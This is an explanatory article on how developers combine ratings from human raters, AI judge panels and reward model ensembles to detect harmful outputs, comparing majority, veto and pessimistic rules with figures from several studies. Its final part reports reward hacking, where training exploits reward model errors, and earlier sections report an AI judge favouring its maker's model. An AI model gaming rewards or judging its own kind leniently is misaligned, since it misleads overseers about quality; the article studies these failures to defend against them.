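A panel needs enough raters to tell a flag rate of 2% from one of 20%, and five are too few. One flag among five is already a rate of 20%, well above the average prediction, so the method declares an answer harmful whenever anyone flags it. In this example, that would catch 67% of dangerous answers but also declare nearly 10% of safe ones harmful, and most of the answers declared harmful would be safe.

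The raters must also know roughly how often other people flag such answers. A pharmacist who assumes that everyone knows the right dose will predict too many flags, which makes the warning look less surprising. Careless raters are likely to make careless predictions too. If raters disagree because their values differ, there may be no correct rating for the method to find.

### Same words, different labels

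Hate speech labels can be used to check whether dissenters read the material carefully. In the HateXplain dataset, three paid raters labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at the posts on which the three didn't all agree. Of the 950 such posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split only between hate speech and offensive. On these posts, all three raters saw something bad but disagreed about how bad it was.

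Muhumuza and colleagues then compared the words that raters highlighted on these posts. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number that at least one rater highlighted. For example, if one rater marks four words and the other marks three of those plus one more, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Pairs of raters who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed about the label.

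If the dissenters had misread the posts, their highlights should have matched the others' less well. The match is fairly good evidence that they weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't prove they weighed the posts carefully. A slur is the obvious word to highlight, even for someone who skims the post and misses that the writer is quoting it. With only three raters and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell lasting differences in standards from occasional slips.

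They also trained a language model on the share of votes for each label instead of on the majority label. This raised its accuracy on the posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" only from 59.5% to 60.5%, not a significant difference. But accuracy counts only one label per post as right, so it doesn't measure whether a model has learned the minority's view.

### Harms that outsiders miss or exaggerate

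A dissenter may know more about a harm because it affects people like them. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues recruited 828 people in the United States to rate how toxic 6,822 posts would be to the group each post was about, such as Muslims or women. Each post had three raters from that group and three from outside it. A score above 3 on a 1-to-5 scale counted as toxic.

Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders missed some harms that members saw, but more often they saw harm where members saw none. They exaggerated harm most in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but more often missed it in posts about Asians. A rule that always uses the highest harm score would therefore override the judgments of many of the people it is supposed to protect.

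Some of the 27.5% comes from chance rather than group membership. If every rater had a 20% chance of calling a certain post toxic, the majority votes of two three-rater panels would still differ 19% of the time. Chance doesn't explain all of it, because Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' scores. Real posts might give different figures, since a language model wrote the original posts and another added the surrounding conversation to most of them.

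The study also treats the members' labels as correct by design. A model trained on those labels agreed with members on 75.2% of 669 test posts, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on outsiders' labels. A model trained on everyone's labels reached 74.9%, only about two posts fewer than the model trained on members' labels.

### When experts disagree

Training doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then each rated the same 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between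 answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor agreement.

The raters agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. In an interview afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

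The scores alone barely distinguish this psychiatrist from a bored rater who clicks 2 every time. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would treat both raters' scores as nearly uninformative. A severity model could correct for the 1.69-point gap between the two psychiatrists' averages, but it couldn't recover differences between answers that the strict psychiatrist scored the same. The interview revealed the reason for the strict scores, and a developer could act on it by deciding whether to require the reminder.

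Graders disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD. Their scores were on average about 0.60 points from the panel's mean for the first two topics and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD topics is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to coherent clinical philosophies. The example of the AI reminder supports this well, but the evidence for the other factors is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same scores again. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales inconsistently. They first state that 5 is the best score on every factor, and later that higher harm scores mean more harm. The strictest psychiatrist averaged 4.7 and 4.8 on these scales,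 which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a strong sense of danger. If 5 was the best score, the same averages would mean that this psychiatrist saw almost no danger.

### Plain mistakes and unclear instructions

Some dissent about harm is error. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these ratings to infer each rater's personal rules. They had a language model mark which features were present in each conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". For each rater, they fitted a short list of feature combinations that predicted an "unsafe" rating, and compared it with a list fitted to experts' labels.

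Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. This is a plain mistake that clearer instructions could prevent. Other raters marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter, so the raters' view was defensible.

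The researchers also compared demographic groups by taking the majority vote within each. Most groups judged some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe. In one, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and then changed the subject. Millennials tended to see this as unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that belonging to a group causes such opinions. The rules are only as good as the list of features, and different rules can sometimes describe the same behaviour.

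Inferring rules from behaviour has an advantage over interviews like those with the psychiatrists, because it doesn't rely on people to explain their own decisions. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may invent a reason afterwards.

Kraus and Kroll argue that the right response to disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so a rater who gives a different number has made a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's beliefs and experience, so reasonable people will differ. Even then, Kraus and Kroll don't consider every rating equally valid, because some raters are tired or confused. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study to find out why people disagree.

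They also warn against forcing agreement with very detailed definitions. They retell a cautionary tale in which researchers at UCLA classified violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

The wrong dose is more like the name count than the sexist remark because there is a right answer, even if most raters don't know it. The pharmacist therefore isn't expressing different values. Developers who treat all dissent as a difference in perspective could miss this, and might report that 20% of raters found the answer unsafe when they could have settled the question by checking the dosing table.

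### How many raters each answer needs

Most projects use three to five raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research asked whether a fixed budget of ratings should go toward more items or more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of real ratings and generated responses from two artificial models. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's were partly random. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could reliably show that A matched people better than B.

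The result depended on how they measured the match. Accuracy compares only the most common label for each item, while total variation compares the full distribution of labels and so distinguishes a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget for the three datasets about toxic, unsafe or offensive language, when 30% of model B's label probabilities came from noise. It also shows the number of raters that gave the clearest result at that budget.

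| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) write that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item. That applies to measures of the full range of opinion, whereas for accuracy against the majority label, one or two raters per item and more items usually worked best.

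These figures are a poor guide to finding rare harms. With 80 raters per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only about six conversations. That is enough to detect that model B's responses are noisy throughout, but it would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Pandita and colleagues also didn't collect new ratings to check their recommendations.

Their simulator treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, although the same severe person may rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real raters along with their habits. On the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the best number of raters for two measures of the full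 distribution rose from 40 to 100. Repeated ratings from one person provide less new information than ratings from different people.

A panel may include no dissenting raters at all. If 10% of a large pool of raters would recognise a certain harm, the probability that a random panel of n raters includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^n. This is 41% for five raters and 65% for ten, and reaching 90% takes 22. The other 59% of five-person panels include nobody who would recognise the harm, so no method of combining their scores can recover a warning about it.

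Including one such rater isn't enough if the majority decides, because fewer than 1% of five-person panels would have three members from the 10% minority. A developer who knows which knowledge or experience matters can do better by reserving a place for it, as Suvarna and colleagues did for members of each targeted group. For example, putting a pharmacist on every panel that rates medical answers guarantees that pharmacists are represented, whereas 22 randomly chosen raters would include someone from a 10% minority only 90% of the time. The combining rule must still let that pharmacist's score affect the result.

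## Majority, minority-veto and any-flag rules in panels of AI judges

Developers often combine AI judges' verdicts by majority vote, which can overrule a perceptive judge as easily as a perceptive human rater. Once a cut-off turns the judges' scores into flags, the developer can choose how many flags are needed to reject an output. With five judges, a majority rule requires three, a veto rule could require two, and an any-flag rule, the strictest kind of veto, requires only one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls the strictest and most lenient rules pessimistic and optimistic voting. Given 16 judgments of the same solution, pessimistic voting rejects it if any judgment is a rejection, and optimistic voting rejects it only if all 16 are.

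A judge's vote can change the result only if the other judges have raised exactly one flag fewer than the rule requires. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) proves the equivalent for majority votes, where replacing one vote matters only when the panel is one vote from the opposite result. On a panel of five, a lone flag therefore never changes the result under a majority rule but always does under an any-flag rule.

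### Misses against false alarms

Requiring fewer flags catches more harmful outputs but also rejects more harmless ones. The table shows this for five independent judges with the same rates as earlier. Each judge flags 2% of harmless outputs, 30% of outputs whose harm is hard to see, and 90% of outputs whose harm is easy to see.

| Flags needed | Hard-to-see harm caught | Easy-to-see harm caught | Harmless outputs rejected |
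|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 47% | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 16% | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 3% | 92% | 0.00008% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 59% | almost none |

Whether the rule requires one flag or three makes little difference for dangers that are easy to see, but the majority rule misses 84% of the hard ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful in a way that is hard to see, the two-flag rule is the best of the five when a miss is between 1.2 and 25 times as bad as a false rejection, according to the break-even ratios worked out earlier. The any-flag rule is best if a miss is more than 25 times as bad, and the majority rule is best only if a miss is less than 1.2 times as bad.

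If each judge had a false-alarm rate of 20%, the any-flag rule would reject 67% of harmless outputs and the majority rule only 6%. Real judges can have even higher false-alarm rates. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models label items from six safety datasets. Working alone, the models wrongly called 36.4% of the benign items unsafe on average. Requiring four of the six to agree lowered this to 21.6%, but it would have been 8.6% if their errors had been independent.

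Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much a developer gains by choosing the threshold according to the costs. They count approvals instead of flags, so their strictest rule, which requires every judge to approve, is the any-flag rule. Their measure of loss is

share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items accepted,

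where κ is the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by the cost of accepting a bad item relative to rejecting a good one. If 1% of outputs are harmful and a miss is 25 times as bad as a false rejection, κ is about 0.25.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They used half the items to estimate the models' error rates and choose a threshold, and the other half to measure the loss, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with majority voting. Choosing the threshold as if the judges were independent lowered it to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors lowered it to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement thus came from basing the threshold on the costs.

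Shared errors weaken the any-flag rule most because it is the strictest. If five independent judges each accept 25% of bad items, the rule lets through only 0.1% of them, but if the judges always agree it lets through 25%. Complete agreement also reduces the share of good items the rule rejects, from 67% to 20% if each judge accepts 80% of them. When the judges always agree, the number of flags required doesn't matter, because the panel behaves like one judge. Asking the same model three times comes close to this, and Li and Hai found that a majority vote over three such answers barely reduced the loss.

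Unanimous approval, which the any-flag rule requires, can therefore be less reassuring than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than approval with some dissent if judges' errors overlap more on bad items than on good ones. Judges also lose their independence when they see each other's verdicts before voting.

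### Fourteen judges that seldom object

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared a majority rule with a veto rule for judging comments on school programming exercises. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help students fix 366 faulty Python programs from 69 assignments, and the same 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

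Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge could have this weakness and still be highly accurate, because only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid, and approving everything would have been right 92% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, but that was only 53.5%, and it accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

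Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the share of each model's comments that were valid, so that a developer could decide whether to switch to a new model. The table shows how far their estimates were from the experts' figures.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original labels | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired labels | 4.8 |
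| Four-flag veto, repaired labels | 2.8 |
| Regression, five labelled sets | 1.2 |

Before repairs, 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing or unusable, often because a judge had named the wrong line or formatted its verdict incorrectly. Matching comments approximately and standardising the labels reduced this to 3.5%. The majority rule accepted a comment only if at least eight of the 14 judges approved it, so a missing label had the same effect as a flag. The veto rejected a comment if at least four judges flagged it, so a missing label had the same effect as an approval. When most comments are valid, treating a missing label as an approval gives a better estimate of overall quality. If the panel is checking for harm, though, a judge whose software fails can't contribute to a veto, so a developer might prefer to run that judge again.

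Jain and colleagues also used the experts' labels to choose the threshold of four. Of the thresholds they tried, four gave the smallest maximum error, which they report as 2.8 points. On comments held out for testing, and without the repairs, the veto's maximum error was 4.4 points. A developer with a different panel would need labelled examples to find a threshold for it.

### Why the veto's estimate is better than its verdicts

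The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and it accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Applying these rates to the six models' comments shows how such a weak filter can still give an estimate with an error of only 2.8 points.

| | Valid comments | Invalid comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto accepts | 5,272 | 313 | 5,585 |
| Veto rejects | 248 | 140 | 388 |
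| Total | 5,520 | 453 | 5,973 |

The veto wrongly accepts 313 comments and wrongly rejects 248. These errors mostly cancel out in the overall acceptance rate, so the veto accepts 93.5% of comments when 92.4% are valid. But it makes 561 errors on individual comments, more than the 453 that a judge would make by approving everything.

This near-cancellation depends on how many comments are invalid. At these rates, the errors cancel exactly when 93.9% of a model's comments are valid, and five of the six models happened to be within about 1.5 points of that. The sixth, GPT-4, was at 86.5%. If only 80% of a model's comments were valid, the veto's estimate would be 90.2%. For GPT-4, the same rates would give an estimate of 91.9%, an error of 5.4 points, but Jain and colleagues report a maximum error of 2.8. The veto must therefore have caught a larger share of GPT-4's invalid comments than average,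 or rejected a larger share of its valid ones.

The veto is much less useful for removing bad outputs from training data. It lowers the share of invalid comments from 7.6% to 5.6%, and nearly two-thirds of the comments it removes are valid. The project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests treating an output as suspect when a few judges flag it, which fits these figures better than rejecting it outright.

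A stricter veto couldn't have solved the problem, because the judges missed too many of the same invalid comments. Jain and colleagues give two figures, 26% and 29%, for the share of invalid comments that no judge caught, so an any-flag rule would have caught at most 74%. If 14 judges had each independently caught 25% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 2%.

The judges' false alarms also overlapped. If each judge had independently flagged 4% of valid comments, four or more would have flagged the same valid comment only 0.2% of the time, but the veto wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid comments. Four flags were therefore much weaker evidence than they would have been from independent judges.

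### Correcting the estimate with regression

Jain and colleagues' most accurate method doesn't combine the votes on each comment at all. It works backwards from each judge's approval rate, using the earlier formula for a judge's flag rate, rewritten for approvals. If a share g of a model's comments is valid, and a judge accepts a share a of valid comments and catches a share c of invalid ones, the judge should approve

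g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

of that model's comments. For a judge with a at 96% and c at 25%, an approval rate of 94.4% means that g is 92.4%. But a small mistake in the approval rate has a large effect. If g falls by one point, this judge's approval rate falls by only 0.21 points, so an error of one point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of g by nearly five.

The method pools information from all the judges. Fourteen models write comments and the same 14 judge them, which gives 196 approval rates and 42 unknowns: a g for each writer, and an a and a c for each judge. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the approval rates while staying close to the experts' figures where these exist. Jain and colleagues gave the greatest weight to getting c right.

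Without any expert labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points, because the search tended to treat the judges' inflated approval rates as accurate. Labels for one writer's comments made the method about as accurate as the best veto, and labels for five writers' comments reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2-point figure is an average over six tests, each with one writer held out, so it isn't directly comparable with the veto's largest error across six writers. But even the worst of the six tests had a smaller error than the best voting rule.

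The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, but the GPT-4 figures suggest they may not be. It also doesn't identify which comments are invalid, so a developer could use it to compare two models' overall failure rates but not to find the output with the wrong dose.

### A median for each of seven kinds of harm

A median works like a majority vote, because the median of five scores reaches a cut-off only if at least three of them do. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses medians to look for harmful medical answers. Ministral-14B, an open-weight model, answered 3,000 questions based on medical exams and research abstracts, and 2,849 of its answers were usable. Five open-weight judges, including Ministral itself, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as false information, psychological harm and loss of privacy. An answer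 was classed as critical if its median score for at least one kind of harm was 0.4 or higher.

The rule therefore marks an answer as critical if at least three judges agree on any one kind of harm. If three judges each see a different kind of serious danger, no median changes and the answer passes. The rule marked 235 answers (8.2%) as critical, mostly for false information.

The judge most sensitive to privacy, Nemotron-30B, gave privacy scores that averaged 2.33 times the panel's mean. Yet only one of the 2,849 answers was rated critical for privacy, because one judge alone can't raise the median of five scores to the cut-off. There may have been almost no real privacy harms for the median to hide, since exam questions seldom involve private data and the panel's average privacy score was only 0.011.

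The study had no labels from doctors, so nobody checked the lone high scores against human judgment. For 48% of the combinations of answer and harm, one judge was a lone outlier, farther from the median than all the others by more than 0.05. Some of those scores were too low and many of the differences were probably trivial, but some may have been correct warnings.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa argue that the median suppresses individual biases while still detecting critical cases. As evidence, they show that each judge scored critical answers higher than low-harm ones. But answers were classed as critical based on the panel's own medians, so this comparison measures agreement with the panel rather than accuracy.

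One of Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's examples suggests that the majority can be too harsh. A 14-year-old girl has returned from Indonesia with a fever, an enlarged liver and spleen, and a faint salmon-coloured rash, and Ministral names the typhoid bacterium as the likely cause. The judges scored the answer 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for false information, so the majority verdict was critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the case is a textbook description of typhoid and that the verdict may be wrong. One of the two judges that gave 0.6 returned the prompt's unfilled placeholder instead of a reason. The judge that gave 0.3 may have been right, but it was Ministral, judging its own answer.

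### When the outlier is the lenient judge

In most examples so far, the extreme score has warned of a problem. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, describe a panel whose outlier was a judge that detected too little harm. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Models from the same three companies had written the messages. The judges scored each message from 0 to 5 on six qualities, with lower scores for worse replies, and flagged whether the user was in crisis.

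Gemini scored the chatbot's handling of a crisis as a failure in 9.7% of the relevant messages, compared with 26.7% for GPT and 30.8% for Claude. It was also the most lenient judge of advice and of boundary failures, such as encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. On messages from Google's own model, Gemini's overall scores were about one point higher than the other judges'. Much of this gap, which Keeman and Keeman call self-preference, is general leniency, because Gemini also scored messages from the other two companies' models roughly 0.56 points higher than the other judges did. That leaves about 0.4 points specific to Google's model.

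In the most serious case, a user at risk of self-harm was holding blades. The chatbot replied warmly and tried to calm the user, but didn't urge immediate help, offer crisis resources or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply a 5 for both crisis handling and empathy. The three judges' scores for crisis handling averaged more than 3, so the reply stayed above the study's failure cutoff of 2.5.

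Using the median might not have solved this. The median catches the failure if the other two judges both see it. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 5 pass on their mean of 3 but fail on their median of 2. But this reply's mean was above 3, so if the scores were whole numbers, at least one of the other two judges gave it a 3 or more, and the median would also have passed it. Only a rule that uses the lowest score might have rejected it.

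Empathy was a harder problem, because all three judges tended to reward warm but hollow replies. On the messages where they differed most from a psychologist, they gave 4s and 5s where the psychologist gave 1s and 2s. For the reply to the user with the blades, the psychologist gave 0 for empathy and the strictest judge gave 4. The mean, median and minimum can't be lower than the lowest score, so none of them could have brought that 4 down to 0. The problem was limited to particular replies, and on average Claude was slightly harsher on empathy than the psychologist.

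A stricter rule for the yes-or-no crisis flags would have raised more false alarms. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of the 173 messages used for comparison. The three judges combined found nine of these and raised seven false alarms, while Claude alone found ten and raised 15. An any-flag rule would have found at least ten and raised at least 15 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a person needs only a minute to read each false alarm.

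These comparisons use scores from one psychologist, who helped design the scoring system, and only about 11 messages were scored for crisis handling. Gemini's 1.89-point higher average for crisis handling is therefore very uncertain, though the differences in failure rates between the judges come from many more messages. The psychologist wasn't always the strictest grader. He gave a reply about coming off an antidepressant a 5 for advice safety, while the judges gave it 1s and 2s, and he described himself as lenient on medical advice. Keeman and Keeman agreed with the judges on that question.

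They then trained their own judge on a weighted blend of the three judges' scores, which gave Gemini only 10% of the weight for crisis handling. The new judge criticised the reply to the user with the blades as too soft, but scored its crisis handling at 2.5, just high enough not to count as a failure.

### Bias that Rwandan doctors saw

A larger study found another blind spot that AI judges shared. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared how five AI judges and six Rwandan doctors rated about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. The answers came from AI models and local clinicians, and were rated on 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The researchers treated an AI judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

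Claude Opus 4.1, the best single judge, met this standard on four criteria. A simple average of all five judges met it on only one, because it included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more lenient than the doctors on eight criteria, and GPT-5, which was harsher on eight. The best weighted average, which gave no weight to GPT-5, met the standard on five. Williams and colleagues chose those weights to match the same doctors' scores, so the match would probably be worse on new answers.

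No weighting helped on demographic bias. Almost all the AI judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the doctors saw potential for bias in some answers. If five judges all give a 5, every weighted average is 5 and no judge is an outlier. The judges didn't fail in this way when they rated how well answers fitted local conditions, so the problem wasn't a general ignorance of Rwanda.

The AI judges also agreed with one another more than the doctors did. Average kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.53 between pairs of judges, 0.32 between pairs of doctors, and only 0.22 between a judge and a doctor. A developer who looked only at agreement within the panel could easily have mistaken the judges' shared tendencies for reliability.

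The doctors' scores aren't a perfect standard. Pairs of doctors discussed any difference of more than one point until their scores were closer, and the researchers dropped 18 items on which the pairs couldn't agree. Nobody recorded how the scores changed, so when only one doctor saw bias at first, it's unclear whether that doctor persuaded the other or gave in. The doctors also favoured human-written answers. The AI judges received a fairly simple prompt without Rwandan clinical guidelines, and better instructions might have helped them recognise some of the bias.

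### Which extreme to trust

The verdict that a judge rarely gives in error deserves the most weight. Judges like those in Jain and colleagues' study catch 25% of invalid outputs and wrongly flag 4% of valid ones, so a flag from one of them multiplies the odds that the output is invalid by 6.25, while an approval multiplies them by only 0.78. When judges usually approve everything, a flag is therefore more informative than an approval, and it makes sense to require only a few flags to call an output invalid.

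When judges flag outputs too readily, an approval is more informative than a flag. If a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs but also flags 36% of harmless ones, its flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 2.6, while its approval divides them by about 13. A lone flag from a panel of such judges is probably a false alarm, so the developer should require several. A lone approval deserves a closer look, unless it comes from a judge that approves nearly everything, as Gemini did in Keeman and Keeman's study. In that case, the developer should discount the approval and keep the other judges' flags.

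Developers can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it will be a strict or lenient judge, because that varies with the task and the type of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the smallest share of valid comments in Jain and colleagues' study, but it was markedly more lenient than the Rwandan doctors. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the judges in *No-Harm-Jury*, scored false information at 0.40 times the panel's mean and psychological harm at 1.52 times. Developers therefore need to measure each judge's two error rates on the relevant kind of output and harm before setting the threshold.

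If every judge has the same blind spot, there is no extreme score to trust, and only a different kind of evidence can help. Shu had seven AI judges assess 3,241 computer programs without running them. The panel was right about 82.4% of the programs, but only about 62.1% of those that split it four to three. In one case, the panel rejected a correct program by four votes to three after one judge worked out a mistaken formula. Shu then ran a fifth of each program's tests and let the result replace one of the majority's votes whenever the panel split four to three. This raised accuracy to 85.6%. The test result alone gave 87.6%, although this comparison favours the tests because they were part of the full set that defined a correct program.

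## Cautious scoring with several reward models

Developers usually combine reward models' scores during training, when the language model changes in response to those scores. A scoring error too rare to matter in an evaluation can then become common. Some developers guard against this with pessimistic aggregation, which pulls the combined reward below the mean when one reward model gives a low score or the reward models disagree.

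### How training finds the errors

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one odd kind of answer, which it rates above all others. If only one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, the error will hardly affect an evaluation on random answers. But developers also use reward models to pick the best of many answers, a method called best-of-n sampling. If the language model writes 1,000 answers to each question, the reward model will pick an overrated one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each update makes highly rated answers more frequent. The reward can then keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

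If a reward model instead underrates a good answer, training makes that answer rarer, so the error comes up less often. As training goes on, a high reward therefore becomes less trustworthy and a lone low reward becomes more trustworthy. In the earlier calculation for dangers that are hard to see, a flag from one of five graders raised the probability of harm from 1% to 3.8%. If training had increased the share of these harmful outputs to 20%, the same flag would raise the probability to 49%, assuming the graders' error rates stayed the same.

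Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper limit on how much the winner of best-of-K selection is overrated on average. If the combined reward's error has variance v, and very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the limit is √(2v log K) plus any error common to all answers to the question. When v is 1, the square-root term is 2.6 points for 32 answers and 4.3 points for 12,500. If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models lowers that term by only 23%.

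### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Subtracting the five harm scores for the fever-medicine answer from 10 turns them into rewards of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 1. For k rewards, the simplest combining rules are

mean: μ = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

minimum: min(r_1, …, r_k)

variance penalty: μ − λσ²

Here σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mean is 7.2, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 9.76. With λ at 0.5, subtracting the variance penalty from the mean gives a score of about 2.3. With the invented cut-offs used earlier, both the minimum and the penalised score would lead the developer to train the model to avoid such answers.

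*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of these rules as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human opinion, so that they could measure "true" quality at any point. They trained sets of five smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on its preferences. The models in each set had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set some starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters.

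The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question. Quality never declined when the reward models' scores were combined using the minimum or a variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it alone. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers drift from those of the original model. With either cautious rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent a decline, while with a single reward model it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

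Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' rewards increased about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean favoured answers that some models overrated and others didn't. A single model that overrates an answer can raise its mean reward, but the minimum is high only if all five models give a high reward.

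The set-up was easier for the ensemble than real use would be. The large reward model's scores were correct by definition, so any harm it missed didn't count. The noise was also random, unlike the oversights that human raters share.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But on both tasks where the researchers tested this, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

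Ensembles whose reward models differed in pretraining did better than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the summaries picked using the largest reward models beat the original model's 90% of the time when the ensemble's pretraining varied and 87.3% when only the fine-tuning varied, compared with 85.3% for the average single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the researchers found the minimum inferior overall, though it did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models.

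None of the ensembles prevented errors that all their members made:

- When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but also makes the summaries less informative.

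Eisenstein and colleagues think the reward models agreed because they extrapolated in the same wrong way. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls in their training data, but they can all agree about outputs unlike anything in that data. Training the language model moves it towards such outputs.

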